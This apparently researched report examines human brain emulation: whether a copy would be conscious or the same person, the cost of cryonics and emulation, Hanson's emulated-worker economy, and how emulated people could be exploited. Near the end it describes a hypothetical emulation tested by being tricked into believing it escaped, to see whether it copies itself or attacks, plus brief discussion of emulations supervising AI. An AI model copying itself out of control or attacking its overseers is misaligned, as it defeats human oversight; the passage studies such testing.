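If someone builds a human emulation and mistreats it, the harm depends on whether the emulation is conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be it, and whether it is the person whose brain was scanned. No forecast covers these questions, neither has an agreed answer, and measurements may never settle them. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter", and that even with a complete physical description of a mouse, we would not know what being a mouse is like.

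### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Biological theorists think it requires living tissue. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He says that although nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, nobody knows how neurons do it either.

His main argument assumes a perfect artificial neuron, which responds to every input exactly as the original cell would. Tiny machines swap a person's neurons for artificial ones, much as in Moravec's surgery. Because each new part sends the same signals as the old one, the person behaves as before and goes on saying that they are conscious. Their experience could do one of three things:

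1. It could vanish suddenly when one component goes. But the machines could have replaced that component in ten smaller pieces, and the crucial piece in ten smaller ones still. Either the loss turns out to be gradual after all, or a single neuron (or something even smaller) makes the difference between a full inner life and none. Chalmers finds that extremely unlikely.
2. It could fade. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while insisting that colours look as they always did. They would be thinking and acting normally, yet be badly wrong about their own experience.
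3. It could stay the same throughout. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible option.

If he is right, consciousness depends only on a system's pattern of causes and effects. A simulated computer really is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, and on this view consciousness is like computing. A good enough emulation would then have the same kinds of experience as the original.

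The argument's weak point is that it assumes the artificial neurons are perfect, so the person would say the same things whatever happened to their experience, and their reports can't count as evidence. The argument depends on how hard it is to believe that someone could be so wrong about their own experience. It also covers only perfect copies, and a real emulation would be an approximation.

### Mistaking the map for the territory

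Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, an essay based on a February 2026 talk in Vienna, disputes the argument's starting point. It says that functionalists confuse a description with the thing it describes, an error that the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead described in 1925. It argues that minds are what bodies do, and that scientists can describe some of this activity as computation if they ignore most of the chemistry, mechanics and electricity in living tissue. On this view, running that description on a computer would not copy the mind.

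The essay compares neural replacement with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. Planks are separate parts with definite shapes, so a new plank can do exactly what the old one did. If neurons are too entangled with the surrounding tissue to be replaced this way, perfect artificial neurons are impossible and Chalmers's argument lacks its starting premise.

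This is a reasonable objection to the assumption, but it doesn't show that emulations would lack experience. Functionalists accept that simulated rain isn't wet. They and their critics disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or like computing, and calling an emulation a map assumes that consciousness is like rain without arguing for it. The essay also dismisses functionalism as untestable, but the view that only living bodies have minds is also one that nobody has a test for.

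According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a functionalist can accept that consciousness depends on a body and its surroundings. If it does, an emulation would have to include both, in virtual or physical form, which would make the task harder but not impossible.

### Why the hardware might matter

Integrated information theory gives a more precise reason for doubt. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains it, an experience carries information, because seeing a black draughts piece rules out seeing a white one. It is also unified, because we see eyes, a nose and a mouth as one face. Supporters conclude that a conscious system must physically have both features. Its parts must constrain one another so tightly that dividing the system would destroy some of its cause-and-effect structure. They call their measure of this phi.

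On this theory, consciousness depends on the physical machine, not the program it runs. In an example from *Only what exists can cause* (2022), a computer made of 117 logic gates simulates a system of four gates. The computer does everything the small system does, but the small system has some phi and the computer as a whole has none. A few groups of gates inside the computer do have a little, which partly answers Chalmers's question, recounted in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), of why an ordinary computer shouldn't have some phi, and so some consciousness. But the structure of those groups is unrelated to the system the computer is simulating. Parts of a data centre running an emulated person might therefore have a little experience, but it wouldn't be the person's.

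Giulio Tononi, who devised integrated information theory, and Christof Koch apply it to detailed brain simulations in *Consciousness* (2014). They argue that a simulated brain doesn't have experiences, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer. Copying the brain's internal states as well as its outputs wouldn't change this. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), two systems can pass through the same internal states and still differ in the structure that the theory equates with experience.

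The theory doesn't require living tissue, though. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), consciousness depends on physical causal structure, so a silicon brain with the right physical connections could be conscious. The same scan might therefore produce a conscious person on very brain-like hardware but not on ordinary chips.

Talking to the emulation wouldn't reveal which of these had happened. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) states that an unconscious system could perform any behaviour that a conscious one can. Supporters of the theory therefore accept that a person's experience could disappear while everything they say and do stays the same, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. They also can't check whether they are right in the most obvious way, by observing how the emulation behaves.

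### What a copy of the wiring might lack

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum draws on neuroscience to address the problem in *Everything and More* (2022). Two leading theories of consciousness allow for a conscious emulation, because a computer could meet the conditions they set. Under one, a mental state is conscious if the person has a thought about it. Under the other, it is conscious if it is available to many mental processes at once, such as reasoning and speech. Mandelbaum thinks a third, biological theory is still a serious possibility, though he doesn't claim it is true.

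One experiment is part of the case that being conscious of something isn't the same as being able to use or report it. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. They could name three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter picked afterward, but only three or four of all twelve when no row was picked. The philosopher Ned Block concludes that they experienced all twelve letters and could report only some of them. Other researchers dispute this interpretation.

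Mandelbaum also argues that a wiring map, or connectome, leaves out much of what makes people who they are. Antidepressants and hormones change how people feel and act by altering the brain's chemistry. A copy of an energetic person's connectome might be "a sickly sloth". Functionalists can reply that this chemistry is part of how the brain functions, so an emulation should include it, as Schons's stricter definition already requires.

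Mandelbaum goes further and suggests that wanting something may require feeling something, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires and therefore do nothing. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. He says that an emulation by definition responds as the original person would, and that employers have never needed to know whether their workers' motives are real. One of Mandelbaum's former students replied in the comments that Hanson had misread the paper, which is about a copy of the wiring alone, and that such a copy would behave differently from the original person.

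They seem to be describing different machines. A copy without the brain's chemistry might be listless and of little use as a worker, while one that behaved like the person could do the person's job. Exploiters could easily tell which one they had by looking at its work.

Many people who study machine consciousness expect it to be possible. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90 percent chance that conscious computer systems are possible in principle. The experts thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be conscious. But Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously.

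Philosophers in general are more divided. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 33 percent accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, more than chose any rival theory. When asked which groups have conscious members, 39.2 percent included future AI systems and 26.8 percent ruled them out.

### Whether the copy is you

A conscious emulation could still be someone else. Chalmers imagines having a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, so having the same organisation as a person isn't enough to be that person.

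On the psychological view of identity, people survive if their memories and character continue in the right way. Moravec held a version of this view, identifying himself with the pattern and process in his head and body and writing that "The rest is mere jelly" (quoted in Shores, 2011, *Misbehaving Machines*). On the bodily view, people survive only as long as their brain or living body does, so slicing the brain kills them even if someone later runs an emulation of it. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, is close to this view in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, where she says, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts."

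Zanichelli and colleagues note that people can lose limbs or rely on artificial cochleas without becoming someone else. This suggests that much of the body is replaceable, but leaves open whether the brain is.

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) defends a strong version of the psychological view. He separates the "memory self", which consists of what a person has learned over a lifetime, from the "point of view self", which experiences each moment. He argues that the feeling that the point of view self is unique is a useful illusion, so a copy with your memory self would be you. As support, he points to surgical patients who wake up as themselves after cooling has stopped their brain activity. But these patients keep the same brain, so someone who holds the bodily view can also accept that they survived.

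### The problem of two copies

Suppose researchers could copy a man called Dave into a computer without harming him. Chalmers calls the biological man BioDave and the emulation DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying Dave's brain would turn DigiDave into him.

Someone who expects to survive uploading can answer in several ways. One is that Dave continues as whichever later being is most closely connected to him, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. Dave's survival then depends on what happens to somebody else. Another is that both are Dave, but then BioDave and DigiDave would have to be the same person, even though they soon have different thoughts in different places. Chalmers prefers an answer that draws on the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. On this view, Dave splits,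 much as he might if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into different bodies. Neither result is strictly identical to him, but he survives as both, which is what matters.

Gradual replacement supports the optimists. Suppose that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in the same way. After one month he is surely still Dave. If Dave(n) is the person after n months, and each step preserves identity, then

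Dave = Dave(1) = Dave(2) = … = Dave(100)

and the fully artificial Dave(100) is Dave. The surgeons could do the same thing in hours, or in seconds, and it isn't obvious why doing it all at once should be different. Pessimists can reply that the stages in between carry the person across. A ship rebuilt plank by plank seems to be the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch does not.

Chalmers leans towards thinking that he would survive sudden uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. He is much more confident that he would survive gradual replacement. Every realistic scanning method destroys the brain before the emulation is made, so it counts as sudden uploading, the case he is less sure about.

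Destroying the original doesn't solve the problem of copies, because anyone with the scan can start many emulations. If Parfit is right, the person might survive as all of them. If survival instead depends on being the closest successor, the person might not survive at all, because the emulations would be equally close. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* leaves open whether two emulations that run in exactly the same way produce one consciousness or two, so it isn't clear how many victims there would be if they were mistreated.

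Supporters of emulation also disagree about deleting copies. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some think a copy becomes a separate person once it branches off, so deleting it kills that person. Others think deleting a branch may sometimes be acceptable if the memories survive elsewhere. If exploiters rewound an emulated person a thousand times, the first view implies that they would kill someone each time. Under the second view, they might only cause a kind of amnesia, though any suffering before each reset would still have happened.

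### What philosophers and practitioners think

About 1,000 philosophers in the 2020 survey answered a question about whether replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. Bourget and Chalmers report that 54.2 percent accepted or leaned towards death and 27.5 percent survival. Philosophers were more evenly split on a teletransporter that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter, with 40.1 percent choosing death and 35.2 percent survival.

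The teletransporter produces a living body, so few people would doubt that the result is conscious. The larger share who answered "death" for uploading may therefore reflect doubts about whether a computer can be conscious, as well as about whether a copy is the same person. But more people answered the teletransporter question, so the two groups aren't identical.

People's views of identity strongly predict their answers. Chalmers reports that in an earlier survey, from 2009, 67 percent of those who held the psychological view thought that people survive teletransportation and 22 percent thought that they die. Among those who held the biological view, 12 percent thought that people survive and 70 percent thought that they die.

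Biostasis practitioners are far more optimistic. Of the 22 who answered McKenzie and colleagues' survey, 73 percent at least leaned towards the view that the best possible emulation would be genuine revival, and 23 percent leaned against or rejected it. In another survey, about half of cryonicists thought that an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter. Both groups have reasons to hope this is true, so their answers are weak evidence that it is.

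Asking the first emulated people won't settle these questions either. One practitioner remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be upset to learn what it was. Chalmers expects most people to accept uploading once their friends and relatives have done it and seem normal. He may well be right, but they would be judging by behaviour, which would be the same whether or not the emulation was conscious or the same person.

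### Who exploitation would harm

| The emulation is | Who suffers what the exploiter does to it | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious and you | You | Exposed secrets, impersonation, harm to people you know |
| Conscious but someone else | Another person, who has your memories | The same |
| Not conscious | Nobody | The same |

The last column is the same in every row because an emulation can reveal a password or imitate a voice without feeling anything. Whoever runs it can use your secrets against you while you are alive, and can blackmail your family or deceive your friends even if you are dead.

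To work out how much to fear for yourself, you would multiply two probabilities:

P(you suffer) = P(conscious) × P(you, if conscious)

Mistreating an emulation would make you suffer only if the emulation were both conscious and you. Suppose you think an emulation is 80 percent likely to be conscious and, if so, 50 percent likely to be you. You would then put a 40 percent chance on it being conscious and you, 40 percent on it being conscious but someone else, and 20 percent on it not being conscious. Doubts about identity don't make suffering any less likely. They only make it more likely that the victim is someone else, who may remember your childhood and be convinced that they are you.

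## Who would make and use emulations?

Someone has to pay to make an emulated person and keep it running before anyone can mistreat it. At current prices, renting 20,000 chips to run one would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. Very few buyers could afford that, so early uses would depend on who wants a human mind enough to pay that much, and later uses on how far the price falls.

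### Researchers and doctors

Neuroscientists can get most of what they want from models of animals or of parts of brains. Shiu and colleagues' fly model has already made predictions that experiments on living flies confirmed, and an emulated mouse could make similar predictions about learning, sleep and disease. If the number of chips needed grows in proportion to the number of neurons, emulating a mouse would take about 20 chips and cost about $40 an hour. A laboratory could run one emulated mouse through a hundred versions of an experiment while recording every neuron, which nobody can do with a living animal.

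Medicine often needs even less. French hospitals have tested the Virtual Epileptic Patient, a computer model that helps surgeons work out where a patient's seizures start. It treats each region of the brain as a single unit and contains none of the patient's memories.

Testing drugs on emulated people would cost far more than testing them on living patients. An eight-week trial lasts 1,344 hours, so each emulated patient would cost about $54 million, or $11 million if run at five times normal speed. A trial with living patients typically costs tens of thousands of dollars per person. Emulated patients might also be able to suffer, and would then need the same protection as living ones. A government or a billionaire might still pay for one human emulation as a scientific landmark. Making it would probably cost tens of billions of dollars, so running it for a few hundred hours would add little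 to the total.

### People who hope to survive death

Cryonics organisations cool people's bodies or heads after legal death and store them in the hope that someone will eventually revive them. The two largest American providers are Alcor and the Cryonics Institute. Figures for Alcor come from EBSCO and Observer's *The Executive Who Sells Cryonics to the Ultra-Wealthy Chasing Immortality*, and the Cryonics Institute (2024) publishes its own. Tech.eu's *Not just science fiction* (2025) covers the European company Tomorrow.Bio. The other figures and most of the prices come from *Nectome* (2026) by Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher and cryonics enthusiast who visited Nectome, a brain-preservation company in Oregon, in March 2026.

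| Organisation | People preserved | Members or sign-ups | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor | More than 260 (2026) | About 1,600 | $220,000 for a body, $80,000 for a head |
| Cryonics Institute | 264 (December 2024) | 2,255 | $28,000, without emergency response |
| Tomorrow.Bio | 20 (May 2025) | Nearly 1,000 | About $220,000 |
| Sparks Brain Preservation | 21 (April 2026) | Not known | $36,000 to $59,000 |
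| Nectome | None (April 2026) | Not known | $250,000 |

These organisations have preserved about 565 people, and the three with known membership have fewer than 5,000 members between them. Harms estimates that fewer than 50 people a year are preserved worldwide.

Far more people say they want preservation than have signed up for it. Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation*, questioned 1,487 Americans. Twenty percent were interested in signing up, and 6 percent said they had decided to do it. Six percent of all American adults would be about 16 million people, more than 3,000 times the worldwide membership of these organisations.

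Tomorrow.Bio's founder says people put off signing up for cryonics much as they put off making a will. The Cryonics Society, which promotes the practice, describes a survey in which only about 55 percent of respondents had fully signed up, even though they were recruited mostly from online cryonics communities. So even sympathisers put it off, though many other people presumably don't sign up because they doubt it works.

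A convincing emulation could make brain preservation more common. In *Less Dead* (2026), Nectome's founder, Aurelia Song, predicts impressive results in uploading within a decade, after which 0.1 to 1 percent of people would seriously consider preservation. Fewer would probably pay for it, but about 60 million people die each year, so preserving even 0.1 percent of them would mean 60,000 preservations a year, over a thousand times the present number.

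### What Nectome sells

Nectome became known in 2018, when it had taken more than $200,000 in deposits for a service it did not yet offer. One depositor was Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Korosec's *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (2018). Nectome had already practised on a human brain. Its team obtained the body of an elderly woman and began preserving her brain two and a half hours after she died, according to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*.

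Song now thinks the work must begin within 12 minutes of death, because blood vessels in the brain then close and the chemicals can't get through. That rules out emergencies, so a client must have a terminal illness and use Oregon's law on medical aid in dying. Two doctors have to agree that the client has less than six months to live, and at least 15 days usually pass between the first request and the prescription.

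The client drinks the prescribed drugs at Nectome's centre, with relatives present. A nurse practitioner pronounces death, perhaps 50 minutes later. The team then connects tubes to the arteries at the heart and washes out the blood. They pump in an aldehyde, which binds the body's proteins together, and then chemicals that prevent ice from forming. They plan to store the whole body at −32°C, which requires an industrial freezer rather than the liquid nitrogen that other organisations use.

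The evidence so far comes mainly from pigs. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reports clean preservation when the team started within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, and clear damage at around 18. A commenter on *Less Dead* points out that the experiment used only five pigs and that the first two attempts failed because of a misplaced tube. The pigs were also young and healthy, whereas dying people often have diseased arteries, and the drugs may take hours to kill them. Harms gives a 45 percent chance that full preservation will prove impossible in at least a quarter of human cases.

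Nectome's finances look fragile too. Harms estimates that it spends over $1 million a year and had about $750,000 at the start of 2026. Until the end of April it sold preservations in advance for $100,000, or for $20,000 to buyers willing to wait ten years before using them. Harms calculates that it would break even with about 11 full-price clients a year. Song told readers to expect thousands of preservations a year within a few years, but Harms thinks this forecast is 94 percent likely to be wrong.

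None of these organisations charges enough to cover revival as an emulation. Harms expects Nectome to set aside about $30,000 per client for long-term storage. At today's computing prices, that would run an emulated person for 45 minutes. If those prices halved every two and a half years, the cost of running an emulation would fall to $1 an hour in about 38 years. Most people who pay for preservation will therefore have to wait a long time to be revived or have someone else pay for it.

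### What doctors think of preservation

Planned preservation also needs doctors willing to cooperate. For *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025, 150 of them primary care doctors and 184 specialists. They recruited them through Sermo, an online network that checks doctors' registration.

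The doctors imagined an elderly patient whom a team had preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest. In this scenario, scans and biopsies showed that the brain was intact down to its synapses, with important molecules still in place. The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information needed for long-term memory and personality, so that revival might be possible even in the distant future.

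That is lower than the roughly 40 percent that neuroscientists gave in answer to similar questions. The question covered any kind of revival, including repair of the body. It assumed excellent preservation and left out everything that could go wrong during storage, so the result doesn't estimate a typical cryonics patient's chance of waking up. When asked more generally whether preservation might allow revival, 27.9 percent of the doctors found the idea plausible and 47 percent implausible.

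Many doctors would still allow preservation. About 71 percent supported giving dying patients anticoagulants to improve it, and 68 percent thought that preservation after a medically assisted death should be legal. Fewer, 44.3 percent, supported starting the procedure while an unconscious patient's heart was still beating, and 28.8 percent opposed it. Starting then would improve the quality of preservation by removing the delay that damages the brain.

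Doctors who knew more about preservation gave it better odds, but the correlation was weak (0.26), and people who already like the idea may read more about it. Those people may also have been more likely to respond, because the invitation's title mentioned preservation. The same three researchers ran this survey and the one of neuroscientists, and they have a stake in the field. Few physicians study how brains store memories, so the survey is better evidence of whether doctors would help than of whether preserved brains are readable.

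### Employers and *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson makes the best-known case for emulated workers in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulated person). He assumes that emulation arrives before AI that can do most human jobs, and that running a copy costs less than a human wage.

Suppose that running a copy costs c an hour and its work earns a wage w. As long as w is higher than c, someone can make money by starting another copy. Each new copy adds to the supply of workers and pushes the wage down, until

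w ≈ c

Human wages don't usually fall this far because raising and training a new worker takes about twenty years. Copying a trained emulation might take minutes. An employer could hire a thousand copies of the same experienced lawyer for a single day.

Competition then favors copying the most productive people, because every copy costs about the same to run. Suppose a copy costs $10 an hour, and a copy of Anna produces 12 units in that time while a copy of Ben produces 10. Anna's copies can sell their work for about 83 cents a unit and still pay for their hardware. At that price, a copy of Ben earns only about $8.33 an hour, so nobody runs one. Hanson expects most emulated workers to descend from fewer than a thousand people, chosen for being both very productive and willing to live this way.

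The number could be higher, since the best accountant may make a poor engineer and some employers would pay extra for variety. But the argument holds if copies are cheap. It also means an ordinary person's brain would be worth almost nothing as a source of labour, because employers could hire copies of someone better for the same price.

### Whether emulated workers could compete with AI

The problem with Hanson's argument is that emulations would be expensive to run. An hour of an emulation's work would cost $40,000 at human speed, or $8,000 at five times human speed, while a skilled professional costs an employer about $200 an hour. AI is much tougher competition, because the 20,000 chips that run one emulated person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large AI model that needs 8 to 16 chips per copy.

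| Competitor | Cost per hour | How far the cost of emulation must fall |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled professional | $200 | 40- to 200-fold |
| Worker on a modest wage | $20 | 400- to 2,000-fold |
| AI model on 8 to 16 chips | $16 to $32 | 250- to 2,500-fold |

The last row favors emulation because it is based on an AI model that works no faster than a person and does one job at a time. For a 2,000-word memo, a model produces about 3,000 tokens, or word fragments, which cost 3 to 9 cents at prices of $10 to $30 per million. An emulated person who needed three hours to write it would cost between $24,000 and $120,000. Models often generate many more tokens while working out an answer, but a hundred times as many would still cost less than $10.

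Cheaper chips would eventually let emulated people compete with living ones. If chip prices halved every two and a half years, they would fall 200-fold in about 19 years. But AI also runs on chips and would get cheaper at the same rate, so emulations could catch up with AI only through savings that AI didn't share.

It may be possible to imitate a person with less hardware than a detailed copy of their brain needs. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match what a human brain can do. About 15 Nvidia H100 chips can reach that speed in ordinary arithmetic, for $30 an hour. But his estimate is for matching the brain's abilities, and a detailed copy needs thousands of chips just to hold its synapses. Developers might need fewer chips if they trained a smaller neural network to imitate an emulated person. They would first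 have to run the full emulation, possibly for years of its life, to produce enough examples. The network would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and it might copy someone's next few sentences well but not how they would change over a year.

Even a cheap copy of a human brain would have the brain's limits, while AI developers can change whatever doesn't work. Hanson's emulated workforce therefore seems likely only if AI progress stalls before AI can do most jobs, or if governments stop AI development and still permit emulation. Much of his economic analysis would still apply without emulations, because companies can copy AI workers too. Wages would fall towards the cost of running the AI, and the best models would do most of the work.

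A few buyers would want an emulation of one particular person. A company's founder might want to keep running it after death, a dictator might want to stay in power, and a rich family might want a parent back. AI could compete even for these buyers. A chatbot trained on a dead parent's messages would satisfy some families at a tiny fraction of the price, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who hoped to survive as the copy.

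### Whether emulation research makes AI more dangerous

Some people who fear losing control of advanced AI think nobody should try to build human emulations, because of what researchers would discover along the way. They don't object to the emulations themselves, since an emulated person would start out with human values and might help keep AI under control.

Nobody can emulate a whole brain without first understanding parts of it, such as how neurons learn. AI companies could use those discoveries immediately, and they wouldn't need the harder parts, such as a particular person's memories or the biology behind human kindness. An emulation project that solved half its problems might therefore speed up AI without emulating a person. Using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model adds to this risk, because the result may be more capable and less human.

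The obvious reply is that AI has needed little help from neuroscience lately. Early neural networks took their basic idea from the brain, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not. One rough estimate credits neuroscience with 3 percent of AI's progress and assumes that $100 million would pay for 7 percent of a year's relevant research. Multiplying the two gives

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

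So spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by less than a day for each year of progress. If both percentages were 10 percent, the speedup would still be under four days.

An average like this doesn't rule out a rare breakthrough. If current AI methods reached a limit and the brain's learning rules were what they lacked, an emulation project might discover those rules. That seems possible but unlikely, and it becomes less of a worry as AI improves without such help. The objection also applies much more strongly to research on learning rules than to mapping wiring, which reveals little about how a brain learns.

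Supporters have suggested copying trusted people to supervise AI during a dangerous period, but this benefit is just as doubtful. If human emulation comes a year or more after superintelligent AI, as seems likely, the copies would arrive too late unless governments had paused AI development. They would also be slower and more expensive than AI, and a small error in the emulation could leave a copy confused or changed. Neither the danger nor the benefit looks large enough to decide whether the research should go ahead.

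### Animal emulations and public opinion

Suffering is a more immediate concern, because researchers will emulate animals before humans. In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposes that researchers assume an emulation may have whatever mental life the original animal had, and treat it accordingly until they have good reason to think otherwise. Laboratories would then owe an emulated mouse roughly the same care as a living one.

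Researchers could treat emulated animals more kindly than living ones by blocking pain signals completely, without a drug's side effects, or by stopping an experiment at any moment. But blocking pain would change how the animal behaved, which would spoil some experiments. Emulated animals might eventually replace many living ones, but researchers will have to kill a lot of animals to develop them. Because copying an emulation costs little, researchers could also easily run far more experiments than any laboratory could with living mice. If the emulations can suffer, total suffering could rise even while fewer living animals die.

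Public opinion could restrain human emulation, but it is hard to predict. Gillett and colleagues asked about preserving bodies, and someone who accepts that may still hate the idea of a copied mind. A Nectome staff member says in the comments on *Less Dead* that strangers are now more often surprised by the science than outraged, but people who sell preservation probably get politer reactions than a pollster would. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed physicians and found that 49.1 percent were comfortable with a patient choosing preservation and 30 percent were uncomfortable.

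### Whose brains would come first?

Animal emulations for research seem almost certain if the technology works. A few human emulations would probably follow, made for science or for very rich people who hope to survive death. A large emulated workforce looks unlikely. If Schons is right, the first human emulation will be generic.

The first copy of an identifiable person would most likely come from a terminally ill volunteer who donated their brain to research. Scientists would want a brain fixed within minutes of death, clear permission to destroy it, and ideally recordings made while the person was alive. Nectome has begun looking for similar donors. Hoodline reported in May 2026 that the company planned to invite terminally ill people to Oregon within months if they gave their bodies and brains to research. Harms suggests volunteering as a cheaper way to be preserved, and notes that if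 an experimental method of revival appears, someone will have to be the first to try it.

Employers would have trouble finding suitable people to scan. They would want workers at the height of their abilities, but scanning kills the person, and a brilliant 35-year-old engineer has a lot to lose. Most early volunteers would be old or ill.

People already in cryonic storage are poor candidates for the first emulations. Harms thinks most of them were preserved more than a day after legal death, so their brains are probably badly damaged. Some future patients will have refused to be among the first. Nectome plans to let its clients forbid destructive uploading, or allow it only after a thousand other people have tried it and liked the result.

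## How could an emulated person be exploited, and how likely is it?

Even a volunteer who gave their brain to well-meaning researchers would wake up as an emulation entirely in those researchers' power. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) counts a person as extremely vulnerable if they lack something they need, only one other party can supply it, and that party is free to refuse. An emulated person needs hardware and electricity to go on existing. Small children depend on adults almost as completely, but they grow out of it, and an emulated adult might never do so.

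In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects most emulated people to fear being stolen, because a thief could torture or enslave them, expose their secrets or waste the money spent on their training. But someone who ran an emulation lawfully would have as much power over it as a thief.

### The story "Lena"

People who discuss this danger often mention "Lena", a 2021 short story by the British programmer Sam Hughes, who writes as qntm. The story takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first runnable scan of a human brain. Miguel Acevedo, a neuroscientist, agrees to be scanned in 2031 and survives, which no currently foreseen method would allow. Other people share the file and experiment on it without his permission, and he goes to court to stop them but loses.

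The scan then becomes a standard tool, and people run copies of it to do routine mental work. Each copy wakes up as an enthusiastic volunteer. Its operators tell it that the year is 2033, because a later date would prompt awkward questions, and they replace it when it wears out. The title refers to a 1972 photograph of a Playboy model that engineers used for decades to test image-processing software.

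In "Lena", people use Acevedo's scan because it is easy to get and cooperates well, not because they hate him, and they would happily use somebody else's if it worked better. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that any of this will happen, and its scenario depends on emulations being cheap to run. But it shows how people could treat an emulated person terribly without wanting to hurt anyone.

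### Forced work

The economist Caplan (2016) predicts that a large majority of emulated workers would effectively be slaves. He argues that people feel little sympathy for anything they don't see as human, so the law wouldn't protect emulations, and that their makers could choose docile people to copy. In his view, employers' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker can do, and copying would let them find out. An employer could start a few dozen copies, make their survival depend on their performance, and then threaten all later copies with pain unless they matched that performance.

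Caplan doesn't expect emulations to be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, with "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". A reader, Jan Mikkelsen, replied that if torture would reveal what an emulation can do, it is reasonable to think the emulation is conscious. That doesn't quite follow, because a faithful copy would respond to threats as the original person would, whether or not it felt anything. But it would also beg for mercy as the person would, and Caplan gives no reason in his post for being so confident that nobody would suffer.

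In *The Future of Slavery* (2016), Hanson disagreed about the economics. Slave owners who controlled everything through pain did best with simple work that people hated, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. When the work needed judgement or goodwill, owners more often let slaves manage the details and keep some income. Hanson expects most emulated workers to do complex jobs, where threats work badly. He also found that docility is mainly associated with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. But he accepts that some employers would probably use slavery if the law allowed it, and that copies of a single enslaved worker could fill all of those jobs.

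Suppose that an emulated worker's output sells for w an hour, that running the copy costs c and that supervising it costs m. The owner's hourly profit is

w − c − m

At today's prices, a copy would cost its owner far more to run than it earned. If copies became cheap and plentiful, Hanson predicts that their wages (w) would fall towards the cost of running them (c), leaving the owner almost no profit. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that if a worker earned only 0.1 percent more than it cost to run, supervision costing another 0.1 percent would wipe out the profit. Forced work would be most profitable when running a copy cost less than a human worker's wage but few companies had copies to run. That period may never come, because AI will probably do the same work for less.

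Supervision might be harder than Caplan assumes. Another of his readers, Peter McCluskey, notes that fast emulations would live for years between visits from a human owner. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would experience nearly three years between daily checks. At five times human speed, which seems more realistic for early emulations, it would experience only five days, so the speed difference wouldn't protect the first emulated workers much.

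An owner might not need threats to exploit an emulation. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical emulation called Emma, made from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers find that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. They keep resetting her to productive states like this one, so she never has to sleep and never grows old. To solve a large problem, she can make copies of herself that each exist only long enough to finish one piece of it.

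This weakens Hanson's point about motivation. Slaves have usually worked badly because they knew they were slaves, and Emma doesn't know. If emulations ever became cheap enough to employ, employers would probably deceive and rewind them more often than hurt them, and someone watching Emma work might not notice anything wrong.

### Experiments

Emma's makers also test her to make sure she won't turn against people. They trick her into thinking she has escaped, and watch whether she copies herself or attacks her enemies. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values change. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again. Finally they sell her to the public, with special versions for armies and totalitarian governments.

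Bradley and Saad say that they aren't predicting how a typical emulation would be treated. Their scenario also needs much cheaper computers. In it, copies of Emma live through about 10 billion years of testing between them, which at today's price of $350 million a year would cost

10^10 × $3.5 × 10^8 = $3.5 × 10^18

That is tens of thousands of times the world's annual economic output. But the story is set in 2080, and if computing prices halved every two and a half years until then, the cost would be closer to $1 trillion.

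Small-scale experiments don't depend on such a fall in prices. Researchers might want to test a dangerous drug or watch a brain fail, then delete the emulation and restore it from a backup. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg leaves open whether an emulated person could ethically volunteer for a painful or even lethal experiment on these terms. Researchers could also repeat the experiment a hundred times on an emulated person who had expected to go through it once, rewinding them each time to the moment just after they agreed.

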